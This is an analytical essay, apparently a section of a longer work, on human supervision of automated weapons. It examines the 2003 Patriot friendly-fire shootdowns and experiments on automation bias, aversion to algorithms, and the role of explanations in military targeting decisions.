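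The later standard is closer to the law, which expects commanders to use information from all sources reasonably available to them. Rogers would have had more trouble meeting it, since the correct altitude was on a screen beside him. But the standard may miss the people who had the most time to act if it is applied only to captains. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed off on the Gettysburg investigation, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk the strike group had accumulated from poor equipment and lack of practice.

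## The Patriot missile in Iraq, 2003: supervising automatic fire

The Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, has a mode in which it fires unless the crew intervenes, whereas the two cruisers would not have fired unless their captains had acted. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three aircrew in total. A soldier approved the launch against the Tornado. The launch against the F/A-18 was automatic, set off by an order from an officer who had not meant to fire.

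John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, has given the fullest public account of the causes. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls warning the Army about automatic fire in 1992, without effect. He put the warning in a paper, but a version of it was published only after the shootdowns, in *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005). He therefore has a stake in having been right, but a British board of inquiry and a Pentagon task force found many of the same faults.

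### How a battery classifies a track

Two soldiers run a Patriot battery's engagements from a van, sitting side by side at radar screens. When the radar detects an object, the computer follows it as a "track" and compares its characteristics, including its flight profile and whether it answers an IFF query, with stored criteria for different threats. The computer then displays a symbol for its classification of the object, such as a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars like the Patriot's own. The soldiers have to call up a separate read-out to see the object's speed.

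In semi-automatic mode the Patriot is a decision-support system, and nothing launches until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode it fires at any track that meets the criteria unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon in supervised operation. The operator can also abort a missile in flight. Hawley mainly objects that automatic mode is nearly all-or-none, with few points at which a person can influence the engagement short of halting it.

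The Army adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in airspace it shares with friendly aircraft, and when the Army fielded it in 1984, it instructed units not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of an interception. The Army was very pleased with the results.

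### The Tornado

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait shortly before three in the morning. Its pilot had just begun to descend, and was at about 18,000 feet, when the missile hit. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. The criteria in the Patriot's computer for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad, covering the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

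An IFF reply in Mode 4, an encrypted code, would have prevented the mistake. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 equipment before the flight, but the board found no firm evidence that it responded to any IFF signal in the air. The most likely explanation was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The board counted the missing codes as a contributing factor, though they might have made no difference if a power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

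The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they did not have the wider picture of the airspace. The board thought they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder if they had had that picture. It calls the battery's operation "autonomous", meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. The people who planned the return routes had also not taken the Patriot positions into account.

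The soldiers in the van therefore saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them and received no reply identifying it as friendly. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had covered generic threats more than false alarms. Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS reports in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that the battery was in semi-automatic mode and that the operator accepted the computer's identification.

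It is unclear how long the Patriot crew had to decide whether to fire. The British board gives about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. Neither explains how the time was measured, and they may have counted from different moments. The difference matters because the board believed that a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, since its flight path was changing and the computer would have reclassified it. A crew with a minute could have waited briefly before firing. The board's estimate deserves more weight because it had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from both sides, whereas Hawley mentions his figure only in passing.

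According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command found no negligence and said the crew had followed the rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but listed those rules among the causes of the shootdown.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. They left batteries in automatic mode against ballistic missiles but ordered their launchers put on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". This added a human step, but because the batteries were still in automatic mode, an order to return a launcher to "ready" now amounted to an order to fire.

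On 2 April, near Karbala, Patriot screens showed a ballistic missile heading for one of the batteries. The tactical director at the battalion's command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he only wanted to prepare. He either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The system fired a missile that killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying back to his aircraft carrier.

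Accounts differ on what the radars detected. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's account that two batteries and the command centre all mistook White's jet for a missile and became "increasingly confident" because their reports agreed. According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference produced a false track that matched no real object, and the interceptor, which has its own seeker, searched for the missile and found the jet instead. Either way, the agreement between the radars was weaker evidence than it seemed, because several Patriots can make the same error for the same reason.

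Riggs (2004), a Texas television reporter who had been embedded with the battalion, reports in *Blue On Blue*, drawing partly on unnamed Army sources, that none of the battalion's data recorders was working. This may be why the accounts still conflict. He had watched false missiles appear on the battalion's screens for weeks before the invasion. Once, an employee of the manufacturer burst in shouting at the soldiers not to shoot, and they told Riggs they had nearly fired at a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had run into the same problem earlier, but nobody told the units in Kuwait.

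Riggs's sources said that on 2 April the missiles launched before the crew could check the target's speed. About 100 miles to the south, another battery received an order to fire at the second F/A-18 in White's flight. Its officers had more time, looked at the flight data and held their fire. The next day, fifteen missiles appeared at once on the screen of the battery near Karbala, which had lost contact with the command centre. The battery had the authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing.

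An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thinks the board judged with hindsight, and doubts the launch crew ever knew they had engaged an F/A-18. Central Command told the Post that nobody would face discipline.

### Why supervising is hard

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, commander of the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked how to make people vigilant at the right moment when their job was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

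The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied boredom among people keeping watch in the 1940s, because radar operators on anti-submarine patrols were missing contacts. He sat people for two hours in front of a blank dial with a pointer that moved one step every second. They had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps, which happened twelve times in each half-hour. They missed about 15 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and between 25 and 30 per cent in each later one. People who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest largely avoided this decline.

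Later experiments confirmed the vigilance decrement but revised the explanation. Part of the decrement occurs because people who learn that signals are rare want stronger evidence before they report one. People who do these tasks also describe them as tiring and stressful, whereas psychologists used to think that watchers were under-stimulated. The size of the effect depends on the task, and some studies of real workplaces have found little of it.

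People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they have not been watching for long. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had participants search cluttered images for tools, in a rough imitation of baggage screening. Participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

Lapses in vigilance probably explain less about the 2003 incidents than Vane's question implies. Both crews saw the symbols and responded at once, but they had little basis for doubting the symbols.

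This is closer to what researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Someone who does a task by hand builds situation awareness while working, but a supervisor gets the machine's conclusion and has to work out the situation once something looks wrong. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 with a simulated navigation task. When the automation failed, people who had let it make the decisions had noticed much the same information as people who had worked unaided, but they understood it less well and took longer to decide for themselves.

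In a 2014 analysis of 18 experiments, Linda Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation generally improved routine performance but made people worse at coping when the automation failed. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning have since questioned how far this applies to skilled professionals, because they did not find the trade-off among licensed operators in realistic nuclear control-room simulators. Their results suggest that expertise may help, but many Patriot crews lacked it.

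Complacency is a further problem. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had people fly a simple simulator while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. When the system's reliability stayed constant, people caught about a third of the faults it missed, but when its reliability kept changing, they caught about four-fifths. People who only had to watch the gauges missed very few. Complacency therefore seems to depend largely on how people divide their limited attention. Some researchers object to the word because a person who rarely checks a reliable machine may be dividing attention sensibly, even though they will miss some failures.

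The Army trusted Patriot without a long record of reliable service to justify it. Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* notes that in 1992 congressional investigators found strong evidence for only about 9 per cent of the intercepts reported in the Gulf War. Patriots had also targeted friendly aircraft in exercises in 2000 and 2002. Hawley blames a culture of trusting the system without question. That explanation fits the Army's training and doctrine better than it fits the crew near Karbala, who had seen many false missiles. According to Riggs's sources, the symbol on 2 April did not look like any of these.

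### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, noted that real targets were rare. In 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) gives the same two figures.

Suppose that Patriot recognises every real missile and misreads one friendly sortie in 10,000 as a missile. The 41,000 sorties then produce 41,000 ÷ 10,000 = 4.1 false targets, which join nine real ones. The share of alarms that are friends is 4.1 ÷ (4.1 + 9), or 31 per cent. A system that classifies 99.99 per cent of friendly flights correctly would thus be wrong in about three alarms out of ten. The result depends heavily on the error rate:

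| Friendly sorties misread as missiles | False targets | Share of alarms that are friends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |

This is a simplification, because one flight might pass several of the 60 or so Patriot batteries. The task force estimated that there were millions of occasions on which a Patriot could have observed a friendly aircraft. Interference also produced tracks where there was no aircraft. US batteries fired on eleven targets, of which two (18 per cent) were friendly aircraft. The share of alarms that were false was probably much higher, since Riggs counts hundreds of false missile tracks and crews held their fire on nearly all of them.

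The average also combines symbols with different results. All nine real targets were ballistic missiles. The Tornado was the only target that a US battery engaged as an anti-radiation missile, so the one shot at that symbol hit a friendly aircraft. Hawley says that no more ballistic missiles came after the second shootdown, so the fifteen on the screen the next day were presumably all false.

A missile symbol on a Patriot crew's screen was far more likely to be a real missile at Al Udeid air base in Qatar in June 2025 than in Iraq in 2003. The Americans expected an Iranian missile attack and had moved aircraft and most of their people out. The War Zone's *Largest Patriot Salvo in U.S. Military History Launched* reports that two batteries with about 44 soldiers stayed to defend the base. Because the same symbol deserves more trust in some places than in others, calibrated trust requires someone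 to tell the crew how many friendly aircraft and enemy missiles to expect.

A second look can also lead a crew to reject a real missile. A crew that caught three of the four false targets in the example but wrongly rejected one of the nine real missiles would fire on one friendly aircraft instead of four, and let one missile through. In 2003 commanders feared chemical warheads, and one missile in a crowded camp could have killed many more people than were aboard both aircraft. It was reasonable to accept some risk to friendly aircraft, but nobody seems to have worked out how much risk the Army was accepting, or to have warned the pilots.

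### More training, or more time

Hawley argues that supervising an automated weapon takes more expertise than operating an older one by hand, because the supervisor has to understand both the situation and how the machine will treat it. After 1991 the Army instead cut training, reduced the experience level of its crews, and put inexperienced people in key posts. Crews practised fixed drills and qualified by completing them. The Army's own board of inquiry considered Patriot "too lethal" for people with such limited training.

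Hawley wants crews to practise on hard and ambiguous cases until they know when to trust the system and when to check it. The Defense Science Board also wanted operators to have more control, and asked for exercises that included events crews had not been briefed on. Hawley says that without such preparation, a supervised weapon is in practice fully automatic.

But training doesn't give operators more time. Hawley accepts that when many ballistic missiles arrive at once, operators who insist on checking each one will be overwhelmed, and that too little trust in the system is then the greater danger. He also has doubts about his own remedy, writing that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for this job, and that reliable supervision of a complex automated system is in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation".

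I would not expect much from training in the last ten seconds, on this evidence.

Training probably matters more for earlier decisions, such as when to switch to automatic or whether a battery that has lost its data link should fire on a symbol alone. The tactical director could have avoided the second shootdown in the time he had if he had known what "ready" would do.

After the 2003 incidents, the Army added satellite radio links to battalion command centres and improved the software that classifies objects. Instructors began to use such incidents in training and to teach trainees how to query the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system can be wrong. The Army also tried out a larger command post, on the view that two people in a van could no longer run engagements alone.

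The results were mixed. When the Army tested new Patriot software around 2006, Hawley's team saw crews make the same kinds of error and shoot down simulated friendly aircraft far too often. In 2017 he wrote that training was still not substantially longer, and that soldiers still moved on before becoming truly proficient.

The Air Force made the most drastic change after the F/A-18 shootdown by withdrawing the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and requiring its own approval for each shot. This gave the decision to people with a better view of the airspace, but Hawley points out that there is often too little time to request approval when a ballistic missile is approaching. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

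### What a veto adds to verification

An airliner with a failed transponder would have depended for its safety on the same software and crews as the two friendly aircraft. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must verify the target, but in automatic mode nobody judges the individual target unless an operator intervenes.

A veto helps with verification only if the operator has evidence that the computer has not already used. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the power of approval, which is stronger than a veto, but almost no such evidence. They sent an IFF query and got no answer, but the lack of an answer was already one of the computer's criteria, so it was not independent confirmation. A fighter pilot in that position can fly closer and look, as a former pilot explains in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, but a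 Patriot crew cannot. The southern battery shows that checking the flight data could work, but its officers had time to do so.

The veto better fits the duty to cancel an attack, which begins when it "becomes apparent" that the target is unlawful. But very little can become apparent to an operator with a missile symbol on the screen and a few seconds left. The operator also has no time to consider people on the ground, whom a stray interceptor can endanger. Arms Control Wonk's *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain* examines images of damage to a residential neighbourhood and video of a US-operated Patriot flying low over the island.

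In 2003, people outside the van could have taken most of the feasible precautions before any symbol appeared on a screen. They could have narrowed the criteria, loaded the codes, sent the radios ahead, routed aircraft away from the batteries, and passed on the warning from Jordan. If a force also relies on a veto, it can test whether operators are able to use it by putting friendly aircraft with silent transponders into exercises and counting how many the crews would have shot down.

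## Experiments on accepting and rejecting machine advice

Patriot crews in 2003 had to accept or reject a computer's classification, but researchers cannot rerun those incidents to see how the crews would have responded to a different one. In an experiment, researchers can deliberately give people wrong advice and count how often they follow it. Nearly all the military experiments of this kind concern decision support, so they bear most directly on the officer who approves a target from a list and has to verify it under Article 57.

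In some of the early work, Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, simulated a job in which operators redirect Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight to new targets, with software to help them choose. Her 2004 paper *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* argued that people tend not to look for contrary information once a computer has offered a solution, and that short deadlines can make this worse.

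Other psychologists found the opposite error. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues let people watch an algorithm make forecasts, then asked them to choose whether to rely on it or on a human. Those who had seen it make mistakes often chose the human, even when the algorithm had made fewer mistakes than the human. Later researchers have mostly tried to work out when each error occurs.

### Nine thousand people identifying aircraft

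Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They had five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer and could not see some of the aircraft's features clearly.

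After answering, participants usually received a recommendation and could change their answer. The survey described the recommendation as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the source as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing. The recommendations were randomly right or wrong.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know a little about AI to trust it most, because they know enough to feel confident but not enough to see its limits. The results fit this expectation. In their model, the chance that a participant would change an answer after the algorithm's advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent for people in between, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most.

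The falling end of the curve is based on few people, because only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly. The advice was right about half the time, so changing an answer was not necessarily an error.

A bigger problem is that most participants could barely do the task. On average, participants got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, and guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an algorithm that has supposedly undergone extensive testing. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after the algorithm's advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right.

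People changed their answers most often when the advice came from a well-trained human analyst, but they preferred the algorithm when the source was still being tested.

### Random advice about whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much greater deference. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight greyscale images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory whether it had shown enemies or civilians, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them beforehand that mistakes could kill children.

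The robot agreed or disagreed at random. In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases when the robot disagreed, and almost never when it agreed. They had been right in 72.1 per cent of trials before hearing from the robot, but after it disagreed, only 53.8 per cent of their answers were right. Whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen made no difference. In a second experiment with virtual robots, participants again reversed most of their decisions when the robot disagreed, and they trusted the most humanlike version slightly more than the least humanlike one.

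People still used some of their own judgement. If their first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot disagreed, the percentages imply that they reversed about 53 per cent of their right answers and 72 per cent of their wrong ones. They were also less confident in the answers they reversed, at an average of 49 out of 100, than in those they kept, at 66. Participants who had first identified enemies were more likely to change their answers than those who had identified civilians, which at least leans towards the law's presumption that a person is a civilian in case of doubt.

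Whether this counts as overtrust depends on what participants could know. Suppose a person is right 72 per cent of the time and the robot judges independently. When they disagree, reversing is more likely to be correct only if the robot is right more than 72 per cent of the time. The robot told participants that its programming let it process images but that it could be wrong, and nobody told them how often. Participants who thought it more intelligent reversed more often. Their mistake was to assume that a machine made for this task must be good at it, and real users could make the same mistake.

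Participants also could not check the robot's answer, because the symbol was no longer visible however long they looked at the picture. Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task as a model of real target identification, in which an analyst can usually look for another image or ask a colleague. Their result is best read as evidence about people who remember poorly what they saw and cannot get more information.

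### West Point cadets and the right denominator

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. Participants judged each aircraft by the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and its tail. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the comparison group.

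The researchers measured errors only for the algorithm's advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could check it by comparing the picture with a guide. They found that cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. They also found that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent.

These percentages are easy to misread because they appear to be shares of all easier trials in which the algorithm gave advice, whether right or wrong. The algorithm gave advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, so 236 cadets with five easier rounds each should produce about 236 × 5 × 4/9 = 524 such trials, close to the published total of 516. Automation bias means following wrong advice, so about half of these trials could not have counted as automation bias.

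| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Same count, if half the advice was wrong | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Model's estimate, wrong advice only | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Same count, if half the advice was correct | 88.8% | 90.2% |

Halving the denominator gives almost the same figures as the researchers' statistical model, which used only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups. The figures of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent are the better guide to what happens when a machine is wrong. They are still lowered by trials in which the participant had already made the algorithm's mistake and had no right answer to give up. If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as they were during practice, wrong advice contradicted those answers about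 199 times, and the cadets accepted it 20 times, or 10 per cent.

The same correction makes the figures for aversion implausible. Cadets would have rejected correct advice almost nine times out of ten, although they had every reason to accept it when it matched their own answer. The likely explanation is that Kahn and colleagues define following advice as changing an answer to match it. A cadet who was already right when she received correct advice had nothing to change, so she was apparently counted as averse to the algorithm even though she agreed with it.

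If cadets were as accurate against the clock as in practice, at 77 per cent, they would already have had the right answer in roughly 199 of the 258 or so trials with correct advice, leaving about 59 real disagreements. Since 229 of these trials counted as rejections, cadets changed their answer in the other 29 and held out against correct advice in about 30. That is about half of the disagreements, but only 6 per cent of all 516 trials, far below the 44 per cent counted as rejections. If the cadets were less accurate against the clock, there were more disagreements and they rejected a larger share of the corrections, about 72 per cent at 60 per cent accuracy.

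People who already agreed with the algorithm probably inflate the aversion figure by a lot. The counts don't establish Kahn and colleagues' conclusions that aversion was much more common than automation bias, and that whatever protected the cadets from one error did not protect them from the other. Both groups score close to 45 per cent mainly because half of the advice was correct and most people kept their first answer.

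The finding on automation bias is more robust. In the model, the odds that a cadet would follow wrong advice were about 0.4 times those of a member of the public. It is less clear that education about AI explains the difference. Background in AI had no detectable effect in that model, though the model tested for a linear effect, whereas Horowitz and Kahn had found a curved one. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. The cadets may also have been more confident in their answers, with good reason.

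Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not, while the public made almost no distinction. (The article's summary statistics give overall rates about twice as high for both groups, so the comparison is more reliable than the rates themselves.) A careful user should respond to information about testing as the cadets did, but the advice was equally unreliable under both descriptions, so they were trusting only a description. In a real force, someone else writes that description, and an officer who has learned to rely on test results will be misled if the tests were poor or the conditions have changed.

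In Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), Horowitz said that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". He sees the result as a sign of what training could achieve.

The experiment also could not measure the other half of automation bias, which is what people miss when a machine fails to alert them. Linda Skitka and colleagues had measured this in 1999 with a simulated flight task. People who had an automated aid responded to only 59 per cent of the events it failed to report, while people who worked without the aid responded to 97 per cent of the same events. In targeting, the comparable failure is to overlook a clinic because the software did not mark it, and the duty to verify covers this as much as it covers a wrong recommendation.

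### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting tool

Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky found a very different result among experienced military personnel. They built a replica of a real decision-support system for targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, published as *Black Box Warfare* in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* (2026). The University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, left open whether participants would defer more to AI or to human analysts.

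In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily on the advice of a human intelligence officer than on that of software. The gap was especially large when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He says the team found no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

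The study deserves a lot of weight because its participants and interface are much closer to real targeting than students and silhouettes. It is also good evidence against the common assumption that soldiers automatically prefer a machine's judgement to a person's. Shereshevsky complains, with some justification, that legal scholars have repeated this assumption so often that it sounds like an established fact.

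Comparing how people respond to human and machine advice cannot show whether they trust either the right amount. If officers approved 90 per cent of badly supported strikes proposed by a human analyst and 80 per cent of those proposed by software, researchers would find aversion to the algorithm, even though the officers still approved most of these strikes in both cases. To detect automation bias, researchers need cases in which they know the recommendation is wrong.

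Likewise, reluctance to approve a strike on the basis of a software recommendation is an error only if the strike should have been approved. When many civilians may die, Article 57 appears to require officers to ask for more than an unexplained recommendation. It would be more worrying if officers overrode recommendations against a strike. Their preference for human sources when approving strikes doesn't show whether they would do so. They might distrust algorithms whether the recommendation is for or against a strike, or they might be cautious about killing and use the machine's involvement as a reason to hold back.

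### Why the experiments disagree

The results differ partly because the percentages measure different things. The 58 per cent in Holbrook's experiment is a share of disagreements, while the cadets' 3.9 per cent is a share of all trials with algorithmic advice. On the rough assumptions above, the comparable figure for cadets is about 10 per cent. Being able to check the advice probably explains much of the large difference that remains, since cadets could look at the wing again, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory.

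Expertise helps when it gives people a basis for disagreeing with the machine. The cadets were better at the task than the public, and the Israeli participants had military experience. But bad advice can still mislead skilled professionals. In 2001 Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder had pilots handle icing in a flight simulator with a decision aid. Accurate advice helped the pilots, but with inaccurate advice they did worse than with no aid. Their performance suffered more when the display showed what to do than when it showed where the ice was.

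High stakes also have mixed effects. Researchers often find that people trust algorithms less as a decision becomes more serious, and the Israeli results fit that pattern. Yet Holbrook's participants deferred to the machine most of the time after a reminder about dead children. People may want better grounds for a serious decision but, if they can find none, may welcome any other opinion.

That other opinion can also come from a human. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a command-and-control exercise. They then faced a dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers (6 million deaths) to sacrificing all the civilians (4 million deaths). After the adviser urged them to minimise total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser changed their choice,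 as did 10 of the 21 with a human adviser.

The adviser then argued for protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their choice again. Sixteen ended with their original choice. No comparison group answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets may have changed their choice only because they were asked again. The question also had no correct answer against which to measure bias. But the near-identical figures suggest that some of what writers call automation bias is ordinary deference to a colleague, which the officer beside Captain Rogers on the Vincennes also showed.

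The accuracy of the advice matters even more, and in this respect the experiments differ from most real systems. Advice that is right half the time in a two-way choice is worthless, so a stubborn person who ignores it will look well calibrated. With a good tool, the same stubbornness leads to more errors. If a person is right 77 per cent of the time and a tool is independently right 95 per cent of the time, they will disagree in about 26 of 100 cases, and the tool will be right in about 22 of those. Over the 100 cases, always following the tool would produce five errors, compared with 23 for a person who always keeps her own answer.

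Each of those five errors might kill a family, and the calculation gives missing an enemy and killing a civilian equal weight, which the law does not. Still, it shows why nobody can judge a force's readiness for a real targeting system by how often its officers resist random advice. An experiment would have to vary the tool's accuracy, let participants discover it, and test whether they rely on the tool more when it is more accurate.

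Participants in the aircraft and drone experiments also had to give their own answer before they saw the advice, so they had looked at the evidence at least once and had an answer to defend. With targeting software, the machine usually proposes a target first and the human then reviews it. Experiments in which people answer first may therefore understate how much an officer would rely on a target list.

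### Time pressure

The experimental evidence for Cummings's worry about deadlines is mixed, although the worry is plausible because checking takes time. In the nine-country survey, harder rounds made people about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer after advice from an algorithm, and 4.1 points more likely after advice from humans. The harder rounds combined less time with better-hidden aircraft, so either could have caused the effect.

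Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey tested the effect of time limits in a 2022 study of simulated baggage screening. People had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray image, working alone or with an automated aid. The shorter time harmed performance equally for people working alone and those who received the aid's advice before the inspection. It did not harm the performance of people who received the advice afterwards. In most cases, the person and the aid together still did worse than the aid would have done alone.

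Time pressure did not make people accept the aid's advice automatically in that study. If it had, those with the good aid would have matched its accuracy. Holbrook's participants could look at the final image for as long as they liked, yet they still deferred to the machine in most disagreements. More time helps only if people can do something useful with it.

An officer with a target file can usually consult other information, for example by opening the original image, checking its date, or asking whether anyone has seen the building that week. None of these experiments gave participants a source they could consult if they had time, so the results provide little evidence about what officers lose when the time for approval shrinks from an hour to a minute. The laboratory deadlines of 4.5 to 10 seconds are closer to the time available in a Patriot engagement than to that for reviewing a planned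 strike.

### Explanations, acceptance and accuracy

The abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports that "explainable AI" features reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation of recommendations. Explainable AI methods show users some of the basis for a machine's output. Greater acceptance helps compliance only if people accept the right recommendations.

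In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people an AI assistant for judging the tone of reviews and answering questions from a law-school admissions test. People were more likely to accept the AI's recommendation when it came with an explanation, whether or not the recommendation was correct. The explanations did not make the human and AI team more accurate than it was when the AI showed only its confidence. A fluent explanation is persuasive even if its conclusion is false, and a busy reader may assume that someone has checked it.

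Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations reduced people's reliance on wrong advice in maze puzzles when the explanations made the advice much easier to check than the puzzle was to solve. In targeting, an officer cannot check a statement that the software is 92 per cent confident because of "communication patterns", but might be able to if shown the dated image and the intercepted call behind it.

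The Israeli experiment may belong with the more useful kind. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's blog, the explanation condition added three pieces of source data to the strike scenario. If so, participants received evidence as well as an account of the algorithm's reasoning. It would then be reasonable for the gap between human and machine sources to close, since participants no longer had to rely on the source alone. Testing whether accuracy improved would require including strikes that the added data should lead people to reject, such as one in which the photograph predates the report that civilians moved in.

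Another commenter on the blog pointed out that even when the evidence is good, the reviewer sees only what the system has selected and cannot tell what it left out. An explanation that accurately lists three reasons for a strike may omit a fourth fact that would have stopped it. Skitka measured this failure, and a better explanation of the recommendation does not prevent it. Officers need access to the underlying intelligence and a habit of searching it for evidence that the target is civilian.

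In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that make people think before accepting an AI's advice, for example by asking them to decide before they see the AI's answer or by making them wait for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations alone did, but people gave the poorest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most. An armed force that buys the interface its officers like most may therefore get the one whose advice they check least.

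### Differences between a survey and a war

Someone who reviews targets in a long campaign may make hundreds of decisions with a tool that is usually right, and may grow complacent, like the people who relied on the engine monitor in Parasuraman's simulator. The survey experiments could not produce that kind of complacency, because each participant made only a dozen decisions and the advice was random.

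Some evidence from outside the military suggests that people form habits as they use AI tools. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) reports that Wharton researchers found people who use large language models spend less and less time checking the results. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had classified images with help from a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away, and they did not improve over successive trials. If targeting is similar, a reviewer who has used one tool for months may no longer be an independent check on it, even when she decides without its help.

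Long use could also make people more averse to machine advice. Participants in most of these experiments never found out whether the machine had been wrong, so they could not lose faith in it as Dietvorst described. The Patriot officers who ignored fifteen missile symbols in Iraq had seen the system fail the day before. A unit's trust in its system probably depends a good deal on whether it is told what its recent strikes hit.

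Survey participants also face no inquiry if they approve a bad strike, whereas soldiers may. This could make participants careless, and a later experiment by Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their accuracy. But the Australian Army Research Centre describes a fear that soldiers who can blame a machine will take less care. Whether soldiers in a real unit take more or less care depends on whom their commanders hold to account.

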